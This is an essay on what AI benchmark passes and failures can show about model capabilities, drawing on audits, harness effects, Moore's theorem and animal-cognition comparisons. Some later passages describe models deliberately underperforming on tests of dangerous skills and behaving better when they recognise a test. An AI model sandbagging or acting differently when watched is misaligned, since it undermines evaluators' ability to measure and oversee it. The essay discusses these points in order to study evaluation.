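Tests sometimes mark correct answers wrong. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

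That is about 82 problems. OpenAI picked problems with many failures, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than in the audited sample, but these 82 alone are 16% of the total. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could make scores too high, while tests that reject correct repairs could make them too low. A model that remembered the published repair might pass a test that rejected other correct repairs. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

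Mathematics benchmarks can have the same problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest set, from 50 problems to 43.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that can solve half the problems will be marked wrong on 55% of them, and the key will cause only one in eleven of those failures. If a model can solve every problem, the key will cause all of its failures. Before using a strong model's last few failures as evidence of a limit, researchers should check by hand that the model's answers are wrong.

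### One model in two harnesses

A low score may also come from the software around the model, called the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the model has available as it works. A long series of moves can produce a lot of this text.

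The extra 37 points may be evidence of Astra's ability even though they depended on the harness. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that an ability missing from a bare model can appear in the larger system. For example, models that could not coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably once their software added steps for reasoning and checking. The researchers also mention the philosophical view that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. On that view, it would be odd to take away the notebook and call what was left the person's real ability.

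Whether the score can be credited to the model depends on what the harness contributes. If OpenAI's features only keep Astra's own observations available to it, Astra still works out the rules and chooses the moves. If the features worked out the rules, they would be doing part of the task. Researchers could test this by removing the features one at a time or by giving similar features to a weaker model. If the weaker model also scored close to 100%, the harness would probably account for most of Astra's score.

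The Foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other models, which is sensible because they all use the same standard harness. The 99.9% figure is more informative about what Astra can do, at least together with OpenAI's software. Someone who saw only the standard result and concluded that Astra could not manage the rest of the benchmark would have been wrong about the combined system, and perhaps about the model too.

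### From 5% to 97.6%

The history of FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that a failed test can badly mislead people who generalise from it to a whole type of system. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

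Corrections to the benchmark cannot account for most of this rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every error had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the errors would explain fewer than half of the failures in 2025. Memorised solutions are also unlikely to explain all of Astra's success in mathematics, since Astra has solved some of Erdős's problems that nobody had solved before.

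It is still fair to say that the best model of July 2025 failed nearly all of these problems. That model may well have been unable to solve them, but establishing this requires evidence about how it performs under better conditions. Astra's success doesn't provide such evidence, because Astra is a different model and may have gained abilities in training that the earlier one lacked. The broader claim that language models cannot solve such problems is false, and nobody could have established it from the 2025 scores, because the models available that summer were a poor sample of all the language models that people would build.

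The same caution applies to higher scores. Yuan and colleagues took GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2% on this tier as a sign of how intrinsically hard such reasoning is for transformers. The later result suggests that the score mainly reflected what that particular model could do.

### When an excuse is testable

All this may seem to make failure meaningless. If a model fails, its defenders can blame the wording of the question. If rewording doesn't help, they can say the model needed more time or suggest that some unknown mechanism interfered. No finite set of tests can try every condition, so the defenders will never run out of excuses. Their claim that the model has the ability would be as hard to refute as a Novelty Horizon that moved whenever a model succeeded.

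An excuse for a failed test is testable if the person offering it states which factor caused the failure, how to remove it, and what result should follow. Lampinen's excuse for the models was that they had no preparation, so he gave them some, and they did well. If they had still done worse than chance, that excuse would have failed. It also helps if the excuse predicts where the errors will occur, as Webb and colleagues' explanation does for sequences with a skipped letter.

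The help must not do the task for the model, as a prompt containing the answers would. Testers can check for this by giving the same help to a system they have good reason to think lacks the ability. If that system improves just as much, the help probably supplied the ability.

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, applied this approach to 12 leading models that process images as well as text. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which of these depend on which. For each smaller task, they gave the model correct results from the earlier ones, incorrect results, or no results. A model that fails to put some photographs in order, for example, may be bad at reasoning about time, or may only have misjudged where the camera was. If it succeeds when given the camera positions, the misjudgement was probably the cause.

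On steps that the researchers classify as cognitive, average accuracy rose from 41% to 72% when the models had the correct earlier results, which removed 54% of the errors. A tester who saw only the original scores would have blamed many of those errors on poor reasoning. On steps that involve space or time, the models still made 72% to 75% of their original errors. Those failures are better evidence of a real weakness, although a factor the researchers did not include could still be responsible.

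Surprisingly, the incorrect results improved performance on the cognitive steps in 10 of the 12 models. Perhaps even a wrong answer to an earlier step helps a model identify which steps to consider. If so, some of the benefit of the correct answers may have come from this guidance rather than from the information in them. Supplying only correct answers would not have revealed this possibility.

When a test counts against an excuse for a failure, the failure becomes stronger evidence that the system lacks the ability. Suppose GPT-4 could reason at length about the grids with a moved gap and still got half of them wrong. Lack of computation would then be a much less plausible explanation, and a capable system would seem less likely to fail in this way than before. The ratio at the start of this section would therefore rise, and so would the odds that GPT-4 lacked the ability.

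## What testing from outside cannot rule out

Even after testers have ruled out bad wording, missing instructions and too little computation, no number of further failures can prove that a model lacks an ability. The oldest result of this kind is about machines far simpler than a language model.

### Moore's theorem

In 1956 Edward F. Moore asked what someone can learn about an unknown machine by working its controls and watching what it does. Each of his machines has a finite number of states, and its current state and input determine its next state. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains his result that, for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

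For example, suppose a box has a button and a lamp. The lamp's colour depends only on the box's state, and each press moves the box to its next state. A tester records the colour, presses the button, and repeats until she has recorded red, green, red, green, red, green. A two-state box could produce this sequence, but so could a seven-state box whose lamp then turns blue. If the seventh colour is red, she can rule out that seven-state box, but not an eight-state box whose lamp first turns blue at the eighth colour. However many colours she records, some larger box would match them all and then show blue at the next press.

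She can do better if she knows that the box has at most six states. Seven observations must then include some state twice, and from the second visit the box repeats whatever it did after the first. So if all seven colours alternated, the box will alternate forever. Six colours would not be enough, because the box could go from a green sixth state to another green state.

With several buttons, the tester also needs a way to restart the box. If two boxes have at most *n* states each and ever behave differently, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* presses will reveal the difference. She can therefore identify the behaviour of a box with two buttons and at most ten states by trying all 524,288 sequences of 19 presses.

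A language model with fixed weights and a maximum input length also has a bound of this sort, since it can receive only finitely many prompts. But there are far too many possible prompts of even 100 tokens to test them all. A bound helps only if it is small, or if the tester also knows something about how the machine is organised.

Fields describes the result as a lower bound without an upper one. Once the lamp has shown red and green, the box must have at least two states, but no run of observations can show that it has only two. Fields stresses that this doesn't undermine ordinary scientific method, because people can still build models from their observations and design new experiments to test them. But they cannot prove from those observations that a model is complete. A calendar program, for example, can work every day for nearly four years and then fail on 29 February.

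He also concludes that no finite record can prove that all the observations came from the same system. The developer of a commercial chatbot, for example, could replace the model behind the product's name halfway through a test, and testers could not prove from the answers alone that the model had stayed the same.

### Three hundred failures

A tester may not care about a box that turns blue after a million presses. She may only want to know how often a model succeeds, and statistics can help with that. Suppose the model has the same probability *p* of success on every trial, and the trials are independent. It fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

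(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on a model's success rate is about 1%. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only 4.9% of the time, and a model with a higher success rate would do so even less often.

This doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability depends on what the tester had reason to think beforehand. A tester who began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would reach almost exactly that conclusion. But if she had watched a nearly identical model do the task the day before, she should suspect her test instead.

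The upper bound on a model's success rate never reaches zero, however many times the model fails, and it falls slowly. It takes about three million failures to bring the bound down to one in a million, and a model with that success rate would still succeed about ten times if people asked it ten million times.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 failures consist of 30 attempts at each of ten problems, and the model either always solves a given problem or never does. Repeated attempts then give no new information, so the tester has only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the share of such problems that the model can solve is 26%, not 1%.

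More importantly, the bound covers only the conditions from which the tester drew her sample. If she used one harness and one style of prompt, it applies only to that harness and that style. Even a wide sample can still miss conditions under which the model succeeds. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 gets the model to do a task perfectly and the others never work. A random sample of 300 wordings will miss the good one 97% of the time. The tester will then correctly report a success rate below 1%, since the average rate is 0.01%. But on Harding and Sharadin's analysis the model can do the task, because it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Users also do not choose wordings at random, and once one of them finds a wording that works, others can copy it.

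### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Evaluators usually test a system in one setting to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far such predictions can go for an agent that is unusually easy to predict. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of causal relationships among its actions, its surroundings and the results. They also assume "grounding", meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the familiar setting, and that the agent always chooses the decision with the best expected result according to its model. The observer is assumed to know what counts as a good result and to have unlimited data from the familiar setting.

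In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system chooses B. Suppose doctors then give everyone a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients had anyway. The observer wants to know which treatment the system will choose for patients on this drug.

She has seen how the treatments work at that blood pressure, but only for the 40% of patients who had it naturally. B worked for all of them and A for half. She has no data on how the other 60% would respond at that level. With the second drug, B could therefore work for anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anything from 20% to 80%. The advantage of B over A lies somewhere between

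40% − 80% = −40 points and 100% − 20% = +80 points.

Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the data perfectly. In one, B would work for 80% of patients on the drug and A for 20%, so the system would choose B. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so it would choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the system has, even with data on another million patients without the drug. The tester with 300 failures can at least lower her bound by running more trials.

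The range is still informative, since without any data the advantage could be anything from −100 to +100 points. It would be narrower if the new situation had been common in the old setting. If 90% of patients had that blood pressure naturally, the range would be only 20 points wide, and the observer could more easily have ruled out one of the treatments. Watching the system in more settings can also narrow the range. But if she and the system know only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, she cannot rule out any decision.

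Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the system's predictions in the familiar setting can be slightly wrong, the range in the example widens to between −55 and +88 points. If the system pursues a proxy for the patient's health that agrees with it at least 90% of the time when the patient does well, the range is −64 to +82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's goal relates to health, the range returns to −100 to +100.

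Some of Bellot and colleagues' results concern what a system believes, as well as what it will do. They prove that behaviour can never show whether a system regards its decisions as fair under one common definition, which requires that a decision would have worked out equally well for the same person had they belonged to a different group. Every pattern of behaviour is compatible with a world model on which the decisions are fair and with others on which they are not.

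It is unclear how well any of this describes a language model, which may have no single goal and no consistent picture of causes. But if an evaluator cannot predict an agent that is well informed, consistent and open about its goal, dropping those assumptions will not by itself make prediction easier. On the other hand, the bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, whereas a doctor who knew how the two treatments act on the body might find one of those models far more plausible than the others.

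### Distinctions an evaluator cannot see

An evaluator also has limits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a preprint from October, builds a theory of evaluation on this point. It describes the evaluator and the system under test each by a partition, which sorts the possible inputs into groups. Each can tell apart inputs in different groups of its partition but not inputs in the same group. The theory's one axiom is that a system's reply depends only on which group of its partition the input falls into.

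Mahran gives an example with twenty worked solutions to problems, and four of them are enough to show the idea. Two have the final answer 3 and two have the final answer 8. In each pair, one solution has valid reasoning and the other has flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final answers, so she has two groups, the 3s and the 8s. She gives what Mahran calls an echo test, in which she sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to her. Three systems take it:

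| System | Groups it can tell apart | Its reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads answers and reasoning | All four solutions | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes |
| Reads only answers | 3s and 8s | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes |
| Reads only reasoning | Valid and flawed | The same reply to a valid 3 and a valid 8 | Fails |

The last system must fail, because it gives the same reply to two solutions that look different to the evaluator, and that reply cannot match both. A pass on all four items therefore proves that a system can at least distinguish 3s from 8s. It does not show whether the system can do more than that, because the first two systems give identical replies and only one of them can read the reasoning.

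A failure is harder to interpret. It proves that the system confuses two solutions only if the system would have passed if it could. Mahran calls such a system cooperative. A cooperative system must be willing to pass and must also know which differences matter to the evaluator. A model that misunderstands the instructions is therefore uncooperative, so failures caused by a badly designed test also count as failures to cooperate. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures would be poor evidence of what it cannot do.

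If the evaluator learns to read the reasoning as well, she can establish more about what a system can know, but still not what it cannot know. The system that reads only answers now fails on the flawed solutions, because it still sends back valid ones. The system that reads everything can pass, and if it does, she has raised the minimum that it must be able to know. But if for some reason it keeps sending valid solutions, it will fail in exactly the same places, and she will not be able to tell the two systems apart.

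Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can establish that a model draws a distinction, but cannot establish that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. A developer who argues from tests alone that a model lacks some dangerous ability must therefore assume cooperation. As Mahran says, Barnett and Thiergart made the general point in 2024, when they wrote that evaluations can put lower bounds on AI capabilities but not upper bounds, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring an ability out. Mahran adds that the evaluator's own blind spots limit what she can certify, and that she gets no warning of them. Fields describes an observer with the same problem, whose Geiger counter typically reads 3 for both a 100-microcurie cobalt source one metre away and a 400-microcurie caesium source two metres away. Taking more readings from the same spot will not tell the two apart.

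The paper has a single author, but its central proofs are only a few lines long and seem correct. It is harder to judge how well its assumptions fit language models.

One assumption is that the same input always gets the same reply, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. Repeating the test easily fixes this. If a system cannot tell a 3 from an 8 and answers "3" with probability *p*, it gets one of each right with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. If the evaluator tries each solution five times, the system passes every time with probability at most 1/4⁵, or about one in a thousand.

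Copying is a more serious difficulty. A system that can repeat its input word for word treats every input differently, so it passes any echo test, even if it understands nothing. Language models can generally copy a short prompt. Mahran accepts that such a system has the finest possible partition and that its wrong answers come from a lack of competence, not from an inability to tell inputs apart. For these systems, the minimum that an echo test certifies is almost useless. The theory is more informative about systems such as trigram models. A trigram model cannot distinguish two unfinished sentences that end in the same two words, so it must get one of them wrong if they need different endings.

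The theory's guarantees also assume that the evaluator tries every input, which is possible with four solutions but not with all the prompts a language model can receive. Mahran's proof that a sharper system could give the same replies as a weaker one establishes only that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists. Whether a particular model could follow that rule over thousands of varied questions needs to be investigated, and the theorem gives no probability for it. Failed tests can therefore still be good evidence that an ability is missing, but they cannot prove it.

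### What can support a "cannot"

To conclude "cannot" from failures, a tester has to add something that the results do not supply. In the lamp example, she added a limit on the number of states. In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) do something similar for robots and other systems that carry out sequences of actions.

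One of their robots works in a café and can pick up an item, put it down and move. The tester describes the world with five kinds of statement, such as "the arm is empty" and "the robot is at this table". For each of the three capabilities, each statement could be a precondition, and it could also be an effect. In either role, the statement has to be true, has to be false, or doesn't matter. On a simplified count, that makes 30 choices with three options each, or about 200 trillion possible descriptions of the robot.

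Verma and colleagues don't need to try them all, because their program takes two descriptions that disagree about one choice, finds instructions for which they predict incompatible results, and has the robot carry out those instructions, normally in a simulator. The outcome eliminates at least one of the descriptions. After settling every choice this way, the program estimates how likely each effect is. In the finished description, the café robot can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. Even then, it succeeds only 70% of the time.

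This justifies saying that the robot cannot pick up a can while holding a plate, and the tester didn't have to try every can and plate. But the conclusion depends on what she assumed at the start. Suppose the robot could hold a second item if it was very light. None of the five kinds of statement mentions weight, so the program could not express this exception, and if no light item came up in the tests, the tester would not discover it. The method also assumes that the robot does as it is told. For a language model, nobody has a list of statements known to cover everything its behaviour depends on.

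A theorem can also show that a model in the class it covers lacks an ability, whether or not the model cooperates with the test. Without a theorem or a known limit on the possibilities, the tester has to assume cooperation, and her reasons for assuming it can be strong or weak. GPT-5 followed queues of 128 people nearly perfectly and made many more errors with 1,024. It got the shorter queues right in the same format, so it evidently understood the question and was answering it. It is therefore reasonable to treat its errors on the longer queues as a real weakness under those conditions. If a model fails every question of a certain kind, its successes on other kinds are weaker evidence that it was cooperating on the ones it failed.

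### Ordinary claims of absence

Holding evaluators to a standard that no scientist could meet may seem unfair. Moore's theorem applies to frogs and planets as much as to language models if people study them through a finite number of observations, and Fields applies it to all of experimental physics. Scientists in other fields have also wrongly concluded that something was absent. Zoologists knew coelacanths only as fossils and thought the fish had died out with the dinosaurs, until a fishing boat caught one off South Africa in 1938.

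Even so, some claims of absence are very secure, such as the claim that people cannot make their own vitamin C. Scurvy among sailors on long voyages was good evidence for this, but a sceptic could have said that the sailors were ill for some other reason, or that people could make the vitamin in different conditions. Biologists have since found that humans lack a working enzyme for the last step in making vitamin C, because the gene for it is broken. This explains the scurvy and gives a reason to expect that people cannot make the vitamin in untested conditions either.

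Logically, scientists are in no better position than AI evaluators, but they often know much more about what they are studying. They may know the mechanism, as they do for the human inability to make vitamin C, or at least have a good idea of which alternatives are plausible. Their subjects also tend to stay the same. A doctor can be confident that next year's patients will not be able to make vitamin C either, but a developer may replace a chatbot's model before an evaluator publishes her findings about what it cannot do.

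## Where the comparison with animals and people breaks down

Biologists can learn a lot from watching an animal because they already know a lot about animals. Kornblith relied on this background when he argued from the behaviour of ravens and plovers that knowledge is a natural kind. He assumed that a capacity for forming true beliefs explains the birds' success, that natural selection keeps this capacity and the success together, and that each species has an environment in which the capacity is reliable. None of this obviously carries over to a trained network, and testers may not be able to interpret a network's behaviour as biologists interpret a raven's.

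### How much a pass is worth

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why the same test result can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a language model. By Bayes' rule, a tester's belief after a test should depend on how plausible each explanation of the result was beforehand and how probable each explanation made that result.

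Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there are two ways to do a task, a general strategy and a shortcut. Decades of research on people make the tester 90% sure in advance that a person will use the general strategy. Someone using the general strategy passes the test 90% of the time, and someone using the shortcut passes 30% of the time. If the person passes, the probability that they used the general strategy is

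(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.96.

With a model, the tester has little research to go on, so she starts at 50%. She also suspects that a model with so much training text could have picked up a shortcut that works 80% of the time. If the model passes, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The evaluator has learned almost nothing from the model's pass, because the general strategy makes a pass only 1.125 times as likely as the shortcut does. With the person, it makes a pass three times as likely, so even from the same 50% starting point, a pass would have raised her confidence that the person was using the general strategy to 75%.

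Psychologists also know roughly how auxiliary factors such as attention, motivation and memory affect people's results, so they can allow for them, but much less is known about how the format of a prompt affects a particular model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model using the general strategy passes 98% of the time when the format suits it and 50% when it doesn't. If the tester knows only that the chance of a suitable format is between 10% and 90%, the strategy's overall pass rate could be anything from 55% to 93%. At 55%, the general strategy passes less often than the shortcut, so a pass would be evidence against it.

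Someone who had tested only people would not think of some auxiliary factors. Language models have often miscounted the letters in "strawberry". A child who did this might be bad at counting. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that a model, however, may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. In that case, the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. This explanation still needs checking for each model, since GPT-4 could spell nearly all the common words that McCoy and colleagues gave it.

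*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* concludes that behaviour leaves too many explanations of a model's success open, and that evidence from inside the network can decide between them. But better behavioural tests would also help. If the tester can think of the shortcut a model might be using, she can write tests that the shortcut passes only 30% of the time. Three passes on independent tests of this kind would raise her confidence from 50% to 96%, whereas she would need 28 passes on tests like the original one. She cannot write such tests for a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and her calculation would also leave that shortcut out, which would make the 96% too high. This is a bigger risk with models than with people, because researchers have had much less time to find out how models go wrong.

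### Selection and training

Natural selection explains why ravens tend to be right about where a hawk is looking. Training shapes a model in a comparable way, by adjusting weights that lead to bad predictions. But the model is trained to predict text, and if most writers repeat a popular mistake, it will predict their text better by repeating the mistake too. Later training that rewards correct answers favours the truth more directly, though mostly on subjects where a program can check the answers. So training can explain why a model is reliable about some things, but researchers have to find out which ones.

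A manufactured system can belong to a natural kind, because "natural" here means "not arbitrary" rather than "not artificial". Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, points out that diamonds made in a laboratory are still diamonds.

Whether models can share a natural kind with animals depends on what holds the kind together. The symptoms of chickenpox occur together because the same virus causes all of them. Vertebrate forelimbs may instead form a kind because they descend from the same ancestral structure, so a robot arm would not belong to that kind however well it worked. If knowledge is like the forelimb, no language model knows anything, and there is no need to test one. On Kornblith's account, knowledge is more like chickenpox, a cluster of properties that some process keeps together. A model could then have knowledge if training keeps those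 properties together in the model, as selection does in animals.

Shared ancestry also helps scientists to generalise. A biologist can learn about ravens in general by studying a few, because ravens have inherited much the same brain. We can learn little about models from studying people in this way, even when the two behave alike. For example, people tend to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama-4 Maverick, a model from Meta, and calls it evidence of "shared computational principles". This may be right if it means only that both reduce their errors in a similar way. But any system with imprecise information can reduce its average error by guessing closer to the middle, so very different mechanisms could produce the pattern.

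*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) holds that similar behaviour does not imply shared mechanisms, but that different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. The second claim seems too strong, because a difference in behaviour can come from the test conditions. For instance, models did worse than people on nested sentences until Lampinen put some examples in the prompt.

### Learning from human text

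Unlike an animal, a language model has trained on textbooks, forum arguments, admissions of ignorance and studies of the mistakes people make. It may also have trained on the test itself. Removing the test items would not solve the whole problem, because many of the ordinary signs that a person knows something, such as giving a reason or hesitating in the right places, are also patterns in text. If a model writes "I think it's Vienna, but I'm not certain", the sentence may reflect the model's reliability, or only what people tend to write.

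Learning from other people's words doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge, since most people who know the capital of Mongolia learned it the same way. But it does mean that testers should give less weight to human-like wording, and more to whether the model answers unfamiliar questions correctly and whether its answers are less accurate when they express uncertainty.

### Asking models about themselves

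We can also ask people what they would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether this works with language models. They ran nine models from six laboratories, three of the models both with and without reasoning, on nine existing evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure. In one evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then objects. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned its right answer in each academic subject, and asked it to predict those rates.

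They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over the models and evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with a record of its behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, with the same record | 0.28 |
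| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The models' answers also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and describe that picture when asked about their own behaviour.

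On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the models also gave estimates for themselves that were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The leading models were not detectably better at self-report than the smaller ones, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

A model's poor prediction about itself shows a lack of self-knowledge only if there was something specific to that model to know. The models largely found the same academic subjects difficult, with only about 4% of the reliable variation specific to one model. The figure was about 97% on some tests of whether agents follow a policy. These estimates depend on which models the researchers chose, but they suggest that testing one model reveals a lot about which academic subjects another will find difficult and very little about whether it will break a company's rules. A biologist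 who has studied a few ravens has a better basis for generalising to other ravens than a researcher who has tested a few models has for generalising to other models.

Blandfort and Pawar did not test people, so their results don't show that people know themselves better than models do. People may not do well either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are often wrong about why they act as they do. The results do show that a model's statement that it would never lie is weak evidence about that model. But something that can't predict its own behaviour can still know other things. Kornblith credits a raven with knowing where the hawk is looking, even though nobody expects the raven to predict how often it will steal eggs next spring.

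### Which system knows

When researchers test what a raven knows, it is usually clear what the subject is. With a chatbot, the subject could be the weights, the weights with a particular set of instructions, or the whole product with its search tool and stored notes, and these can give different results. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and Blandfort and Pawar found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question about its record with reasoning on but refused to answer it with reasoning off.

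Biologists face a similar choice with ants, since a colony can find the shortest path to food although no single ant has compared the paths. They say whether they mean the ant or the colony. AI researchers can likewise say what they mean by "the model", but until they do, the claim "the model knows the way to the museum" is incomplete.

It is also unclear which environment a model should be judged in. A plover's way of spotting predators developed on beaches, so a beach is the natural place to judge it. A chatbot answers schoolchildren, lawyers and patients, and the mix changes whenever the company finds new customers. It could be reliable about homework and unreliable about medicines. On Kornblith's account, a claim about what a model knows therefore has to specify the questions as well as the system, which makes the claim narrower but not false.

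### Revision by the makers

Animals and people change as they learn, but a developer can alter a model in an afternoon. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour to teach them to predict it. The models learned to make some of these predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

Revision makes it hard to draw lasting conclusions about a product. It matters much less for conclusions about a particular set of weights, which do not change unless someone changes them. A researcher who keeps a copy can test it again years later. We can therefore be confident that one version knew a drug's dosage in May, even if nobody can say what the current version knows.

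### When the model recognises a test

People often know when they are being tested. A driver who keeps to the speed limit during a driving test has shown that she can do so, but not that she will when nobody is watching. Likewise, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results are evidence of its ability but poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

A model that recognised a test of a dangerous skill might fail on purpose, so its failure would be weak evidence that it lacks the skill. A person could also do this, but a raven could hardly do so because it has no idea what the experimenter hopes to find. Models, however, train on text that describes evaluations and their purpose.

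Blandfort and Pawar say that their controls cannot detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Some leading models almost never misbehaved in their tests of agents. Those models might behave that way everywhere, or they might have noticed the test. Making a test more realistic should help, but a tester who sees no sign that a model noticed cannot be sure that it didn't.

### Copies and resets

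Models also have some advantages as subjects. A person asked the same question in twenty wordings will remember the first answer and try to be consistent. An ethologist cannot return an animal to an earlier state and repeat a trial with one detail changed. With a model whose weights are stored, an experimenter can ask each question in a new conversation that starts from the same state, change one word, and see what difference it makes.

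Researchers can run repeated tests on identical copies of an AI system, which makes it easier to check whether an answer depends on the facts in the prompt, whether a success was luck, and whether an excuse for failure is valid. Other laboratories can also repeat the work on identical copies, whereas a second group of children always differs somewhat from the first.

Long tasks are expensive, which limits the number of trials in practice. Blandfort and Pawar had to limit their measurements of agents for this reason. Running more copies of a model also doesn't add more subjects. A thousand runs provide a lot of evidence about that model, but as evidence about other models they are closer to a study of one person than to a study of a thousand. Outside researchers who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot store the weights or check that the company hasn't changed them, so they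 lose much of the advantage over research on animals and people unless the developer cooperates.

In the invented example, these advantages let the tester run her 28 tests before lunch, though she still has to make them independent.

### Inflated human standards

Some apparent differences between models and people come from overestimating people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental capacity by its human version and exaggerating how well humans perform. He takes the idea from animal research, where experimenters have compared children who sat on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced a stranger through Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in results to the chimpanzees' minds.

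Buckner thinks critics undercount human experience when they complain that neural networks need far too much data. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had played more than 100 million games against itself when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, while Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. But a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes has had far more than the one example she seems to have had. At the ten to twelve images a second that Buckner gives for human vision, she has had 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy from different angles, and her brain may replay them many times in her sleep. He suggests that it would be fair to count those ten minutes as tens of thousands of training examples.

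That count is generous, because a learner gets less from thousands of nearly identical views of one toy than from the same number of different toys. It also doesn't close the gap between Lee and AlphaGo. Buckner also left language out of his article, but his general point applies to language models. Someone who says that a model doesn't know a fact because its answer varies with the wording should check how much people's answers vary. Similarly, a claim that a model cannot explain its own behaviour should rest on a comparison with real people, who don't have perfect insight into themselves.

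Buckner is also suspicious of words like "real" and "genuine". He cites critics for whom real learning requires being able to prove what one has learned, as a student might prove a theorem from formal definitions. That standard would exclude children learning to walk. Such words also allow critics to raise the requirement each time a machine meets it. This is a fair warning, but "real" can have a testable meaning. For example, saying that a model isn't really adding but has memorised the sums implies that it will fail on new sums.

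Millière and Rathkopf call a related bias "mechanistic chauvinism". It is the assumption that if a model reaches human-level results by a different method, the method cannot be general and the model lacks the competence. They give the example of a general algorithm for addition, which counts as competence even if no human has ever added that way. People also add by different methods, such as with an abacus or on paper, and are still considered able to add.

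A model shouldn't be dismissed just for being different from animals and people, but a tester who sees it pass still doesn't know which method it used. An unfamiliar method might be fully general, or it might be a shortcut that fails in new cases. She can want more tests before trusting it without counting its unfamiliarity against it.

### People as a starting point

One could reply that researchers have no standard to use except the human one, since humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from what humans write. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but deny that it has to end there. They take from Boyle the idea of an investigative kind, a group of things that researchers provisionally treat as belonging together because they expect to find a common mechanism or structure. Researchers use the human examples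 to decide what to look for, but a member of the group need not have every feature of those examples. They may redraw or split the group in light of what they find.

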